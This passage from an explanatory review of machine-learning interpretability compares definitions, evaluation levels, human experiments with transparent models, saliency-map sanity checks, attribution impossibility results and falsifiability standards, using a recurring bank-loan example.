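| Definition | What it captures | What it omits | Is 2*A* − *B* interpretable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference equivariance | Whether a user reaches the model's answers | Which users count, and how much effort they can make | Yes for a clerk who can do the sum; no for an officer who reasons only about income and debt |
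| Standard Interpretable Model | Shared meanings, dependence on concepts and manageable formulas | Where the user's vocabulary and limits come from | No, unless *A* and *B* belong to the user's vocabulary |
| Complexity | How fast a computer can answer a chosen question | People, and the meaning of the inputs | With yes-or-no inputs, its class ranks above neural networks for finding the smallest change |
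| Causal abstraction | Whether an algorithm matches a network's inner workings | Whether anyone understands the algorithm, and whether it is the only one | It passes trivially, as its own algorithm |

Only the first two can rule out the formula, and only after the bank has described what its loan officers know. If that description overstates their knowledge, the formula will count as interpretable even though the officers can't tell an applicant why she was refused.

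## How are interpretations tested without an agreed definition?

If the bank isn't sure it has described its loan officers correctly, it can give them explanations and see what they do. In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed testing interpretations at three levels, which differ in who takes part and how realistic the task is.

### Real tasks, simplified tasks and proxies

In an application-grounded test, people use the explanations in their real work. Loan officers might review old refusals with and without explanations while the bank counts how many wrong refusals they catch. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the example of a homework-hint system, which researchers can judge by how well students do on a later test. They also recommend comparing the system's explanations with ones written by people.

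In a human-grounded test, lay people do a simpler task that keeps the essence of the real one. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict a model's output, or say what would have to change for the output to be different. Choosing between explanations is the weakest of these tasks because it measures only preference, and people could easily prefer an explanation that is clear but false, like the bank's letter about debts.

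A functionally-grounded test involves no people and compares methods on a proxy, such as the number of rules.

| Level | Cost | How much a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | High, because it takes up experts' time | Strong evidence for that job, less for others |
| Human-grounded | Moderate, with a larger pool of participants | Evidence about explanations in general, which may not carry over to experts at work |
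| Functionally-grounded | Low | Little, unless people have already shown that the proxy matters |

Doshi-Velez and Kim consider proxies most appropriate for types of model that have already passed tests with people. They also accept proxies when a method is immature or when experiments on people would be unethical. To connect the levels, they suggest a large table with a row for each real task, a column for each method, and a measured result in each cell. Researchers could then look for patterns that predict which method suits a new task. But the table would be very expensive to fill, because each cell requires an experiment in a real application.

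### Do transparent models help people make decisions?

One set of human-grounded experiments shows why a good result on one test can't substitute for a good result on another. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked 3,800 people to estimate apartment prices in New York with help from a linear model. Some participants saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. The versions gave the same rounded prediction for every test apartment except one, so differences in participants' behaviour came almost entirely from how the researchers presented the model.

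The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. The others guessed what the model would predict before seeing each prediction. People who saw the weights of the two-input model were clearly the best at this. On ordinary apartments, however, they followed the model's predictions no more closely than people with the eight-input black box followed theirs. Everyone would have been more accurate, on average, by copying the model.

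The last test apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it valued this apartment at $700,000 more than an otherwise identical one with a single bathroom. People who could see the model's weights corrected this inflated price less than people who couldn't, even though the bathroom weight that caused the error was on their screens. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high, gave much the same results.

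In the third experiment, participants made their own estimates before they saw the model. The researchers then measured how far each person moved towards its prediction:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,200,000 and settles on $900,000 has a weight of advice of 0.25. The two-input transparent model and the eight-input black box influenced people about equally by this measure. People who saw the weights corrected the mistakes better than in the earlier experiments, perhaps because they had already looked carefully at each apartment. In the fourth experiment, a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual almost eliminated the disadvantage of seeing the weights.

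Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect information overload. People who saw all eight weights were the worst at predicting the model's output, worse even than people who saw no weights. The researchers had not planned that comparison, but the pattern appeared in both of the first two experiments.

People could predict the output of the transparent two-input model best, so it was the most interpretable of the four by the definition that Kim, Khanna and Koyejo used for MMD-critic. It still didn't improve people's decisions. The participants were lay people recruited online, and a loan officer who used the same formula every day might cope better with its weights. But *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Spillner and colleagues as evidence that explanations do not reliably improve people's performance.

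### Explanations that barely depend on the model

An explanation can also look right but have little to do with the model. Researchers often display attributions for an image as a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether these maps change when the network changes.

One test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. Another shuffles the labels of the training pictures and trains a network until it has memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Neither the fully randomised network nor the one trained on shuffled labels can recognise new pictures, so a map that explains a properly trained network should look different for these two.

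When researchers randomised a network's layers, maps based on plain gradients changed, as did those from GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer to find important regions. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced almost the same map however many layers they randomised. So did Guided GradCAM, which combines GradCAM with guided backpropagation. An edge detector, which uses neither a model nor training data, produced strikingly similar pictures. An engineer looking for a fault in a network would learn very little from a map that stays almost the same when the layers are randomised.

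Integrated gradients gave a mixed result, which a model with four pixels can illustrate. If the model is a weighted sum and the baseline is black, each pixel's attribution is its brightness times its weight:

| Pixel | Brightness | Trained weight | Attribution | Random weight | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 | −0.5 | −0.45 |
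| 4 | 0.8 | −0.4 | −0.32 | 0.6 | 0.48 |

If the map shows only the size of each attribution, both versions highlight pixels 3 and 4 and leave the background dark. But the signs show that the two models treat those pixels in opposite ways. Adebayo and colleagues found the same effect with a photograph of a bird. The bird's outline was still visible in the integrated-gradients map after they randomised several blocks of layers, but the ranking of pixels by signed attribution stopped resembling the original almost immediately.

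*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of these tests depend on the task and the data. When its researchers put several objects in the same picture and trained networks to label a particular one, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. A method that fails on one dataset may therefore pass on another.

Passing the test proves even less, because a map of random noise would also pass if it changed with every new set of weights. Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that the maps from its image model changed substantially after its weights were randomised, and therefore suggests that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The result shows that the maps depend on the weights, but they could still highlight the wrong regions.

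### Questions that attributions cannot answer

Even an attribution that depends on the model in the right way may not support the conclusion someone draws from it. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that complete and linear attribution methods can do no better than guessing for three common uses: describing how a model behaves near one case, finding inputs the model shouldn't rely on, and telling people what to change to get a different decision.

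Suppose an applicant earns 50, the baseline applicant earns 40, and they are otherwise identical. Two models each score the applicant 0.4 higher than the baseline. In one model the score keeps rising with income, while in the other it peaks at an income of 48 and then falls. A complete method has to attribute 0.4 to income in both cases, because nothing else differs. The applicant therefore can't learn from the attribution whether earning slightly more would help, but the bank can find out by running the model with an income of 51.

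This problem doesn't arise with the bank's three-weight formula, where more income always helps. Running the model repeatedly also takes a lot of computation if the question involves many inputs at once. With 20 inputs, the bank needs 20 extra runs to try one change to each input, but 190 to try one change to each pair.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete (meaning that it orders every pair). Suppose again that income and address coincide in the bank's records, and that two equally accurate networks rely on different ones. A faithful ranking puts income first for one network and address first for the other, so retraining could reverse it. The bank could keep the ranking stable by calling the two inputs tied, but the ranking would then be incomplete. Software has checked the proof, so a logical error is unlikely,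 but the proof doesn't show how often real networks switch from one input to the other when retrained.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) showed that ordinary attributions can fail on very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs, and proposed scoring groups of inputs instead. A joint score for income and address might well be more stable, but an official checking for discrimination needs to know whether the network uses addresses, and the joint score wouldn't show that.

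### When tests of faithfulness disagree

Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that several tests are meant to measure faithfulness and that a method may pass some and fail others. Besides randomising weights, researchers can change the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and measure how much the output changes, or remove those inputs from the data and retrain the model.

Suppose the bank's network relies entirely on income, and the explanation correctly lists income as the only important input. Replacing applicants' incomes with the average changes their scores a lot, so the explanation passes. But if the bank deletes income and retrains, the new network can use address instead and predict just as well, which makes income look unimportant. The retraining test is less informative here because it measures whether good predictions require income, not whether the original network uses it.

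Researchers also check explanations against those of experts, and AI systems that do interpretability research have made this more common. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an agent from Claude Opus 4.1 that ran experiments on parts of language models and described what each part does. They tried it on six circuit-analysis tasks that people had already published, and another language model judged how well the descriptions matched. The agent did fairly well, but the researchers found three reasons to distrust that result:

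- **The experts may be wrong or incomplete.** Earlier researchers had described one component as attending to the previous token. In 150 new texts, that token received the most attention only 42% of the time.
- **The agent may already know the answer.** Claude showed signs of having memorised at least one published analysis, and could guess others from superficial clues.
- **A matching answer says little about the research behind it.** A simpler system, which received a fixed set of results and designed no experiments, did about as well.

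Haklay and colleagues propose a test that checks, without expert answers, whether components with the same described function are interchangeable. If two components do the same job, swapping them should make little difference to the model. This avoids the problem of memorised answers, but two components could be interchangeable and still have the wrong description.

### What researchers and practitioners actually test

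Moshkovitz and colleagues provide the best evidence of how often people run any of these tests, because they also used their language model to record which tests researchers claim to include in their papers. The main analysis covers 617 papers, nominally from 2023 and 2024, though the results include one 2025 conference.

| What the paper claims | NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR | CVPR 2025 | ACL 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
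| A new method as its main contribution | 77% | 77% | 66% |
| A formal definition of interpretability or explainability | 11% | 0% | 4% |
| A test of faithfulness | 56% | 62% | 55% |
| A study with users | 11% | 19% | 20% |

About half the papers claim to check whether an explanation matches the model, but few check whether it helps anyone. The language model recorded only whether a paper claimed to run a test, so some of the faithfulness tests may be poor. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that user studies are more common at human-computer interaction conferences, which they did not include.

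The 88% agreement is based on only 25 manual checks, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. Errors matter most for rare answers. If no papers contained user studies, a language model with an 11% false-positive rate would still report them in 11% of papers. However, the figure was close to 11% at almost every machine-learning conference, and a user study is fairly easy to recognise. The CVPR percentages are consistent with a total of only 26 papers, so its 19% probably represents five of them.

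The survey of practitioners suggests that many people use explanations without testing them properly. Of the 34 respondents who had used post-hoc methods, 15 (44.1%) said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. They could give several answers about how they had evaluated correctness:

| How they evaluated explanations | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Compared them with expert knowledge | 15 (44.1%) |
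| Ran sanity checks relevant to the problem | 13 (38.2%) |
| Used a quantitative measure | 12 (35.3%) |
| Ran a user study | 4 (11.8%) |
| Did not evaluate them, but they matched expectations | 5 (14.7%) |
| Did not evaluate them and were unsure | 3 (8.8%) |

Matching expectations is a particularly bad reason to trust an explanation. The bank's letter about debts was false, but it would have matched everyone's expectations. Checking explanations against expert knowledge has a similar weakness. The asthma rule looked wrong to anyone who knew that asthma is dangerous, but the model had learned exactly that rule.

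The survey covered 34 people, mostly academics, who can't represent everyone who uses these methods. The sample was not random, and even in a random sample of that size, the 44.1% figure would have a margin of error of about 17 points either way. Moshkovitz and colleagues also conclude that practitioners ignore existing measures because nobody has shown that these measures matter in real work. That may be true, but the survey had no question about why people had avoided the measures.

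They propose treating each proxy as a hypothesis about a particular task. The bank could test once whether its officers catch more mistakes with shorter lists of reasons. If they do, engineers could use length as a proxy when they improve explanations for that job, without recruiting officers to test every new version. This is a practical way to connect the three levels, although the bank would need to repeat the test if the job changed.

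### Judging interpretations by the decisions they lead to

Orgad and colleagues propose judging interpretability research by its actionability, meaning how far its findings lead people to make decisions they would not have made otherwise. Those decisions must serve some goal outside interpretability.

A finding's actionability depends on how concrete its proposed action is and how well researchers have tested that action. "Our finding may help fairness" scores low on both. "Remove the branch code and retrain" is concrete but untested. If the bank does this and then finds fewer wrongful refusals among southern applicants, the finding scores high on both.

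Orgad and colleagues also complain that researchers compare interpretability methods only with each other. They want comparisons to include ordinary alternatives such as prompting and further training. On AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for steering language models, those alternatives often outperformed interpretability methods. In Guide Labs' own results for Steerling-8B, describing a concept in the prompt scored about as well as steering.

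In 2025, Agia and colleagues used influence functions to find demonstrations that were harming a robot's training, and got the best results to date with 33% of the original data. Schut and colleagues extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. Orgad and colleagues admit that such successes are a small part of the literature.

David Bau objects that nobody can predict which curiosity-driven work will prove useful. Orgad and colleagues largely agree, and don't ask every paper to produce an immediate application. Their standard therefore makes more sense for judging a line of research over several years than for deciding whether to accept one paper.

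A deeper objection is that something can be useful without anyone understanding the model. Chen, Li and colleagues embrace this in *Interpretable Machine Learning: Moving From Mythos to Diagnostics* (2021). They want interpretability methods to be narrow tools tested for specific uses, much as an X-ray can reveal a broken bone without giving a doctor a broad understanding of the patient's health. In the apartment experiments, the note about unusual apartments helped people correct the model even though it contained no information about how the model worked.

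That is enough for some purposes. If the bank wants only to catch bad decisions, a reliable warning is more useful than an explanation that officers ignore. But a useful result doesn't show that the explanation behind it is right. An engineer might delete a feature she believes represents address, and refusals might become fairer even though the feature actually represented income. She would then be wrong about how the network will treat well-paid applicants from the south. Orgad and colleagues partly address this by also requiring that changes to the identified parts of a model have the predicted effects.

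### Claims that could turn out to be wrong

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) want claims about a model to be falsifiable, meaning an experiment could prove them wrong; reproducible, meaning the same mechanism appears again under varied conditions; and predictive, meaning they can be used to predict behaviour nobody has yet observed.

Their example is a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish as the masculine "el doctor". Suppose that every doctor in the training text is a man and every man is a doctor, and that one neuron determines the masculine form. An analyst could say that the neuron detects doctors, which would suggest bias, or that it detects men, which would not. Both claims fit all the training text, much as several circuits fitted the tiny networks that Méloux and colleagues studied. They make different predictions for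 new sentences:

| New sentence mentions | If the neuron detects doctors | If it detects men |
|---|---|---|
| A woman who is a doctor | Active | Inactive |
| A man who is a teacher | Inactive | Active |

An analyst who commits to one column before running the sentences makes a claim that the results can contradict. Lee and colleagues cite a 2024 example of an interpretation that failed. Researchers used a sparse autoencoder to identify a feature for refusing requests in chat conversations, but the feature did not generalise to ordinary web text.

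They rate four common families of methods against their standards:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottlenecks | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention weights | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

These are the researchers' judgments, not experimental results, and some depend on how people use a method. For example, a probe alone can test whether a network contains information but not whether the network uses that information.
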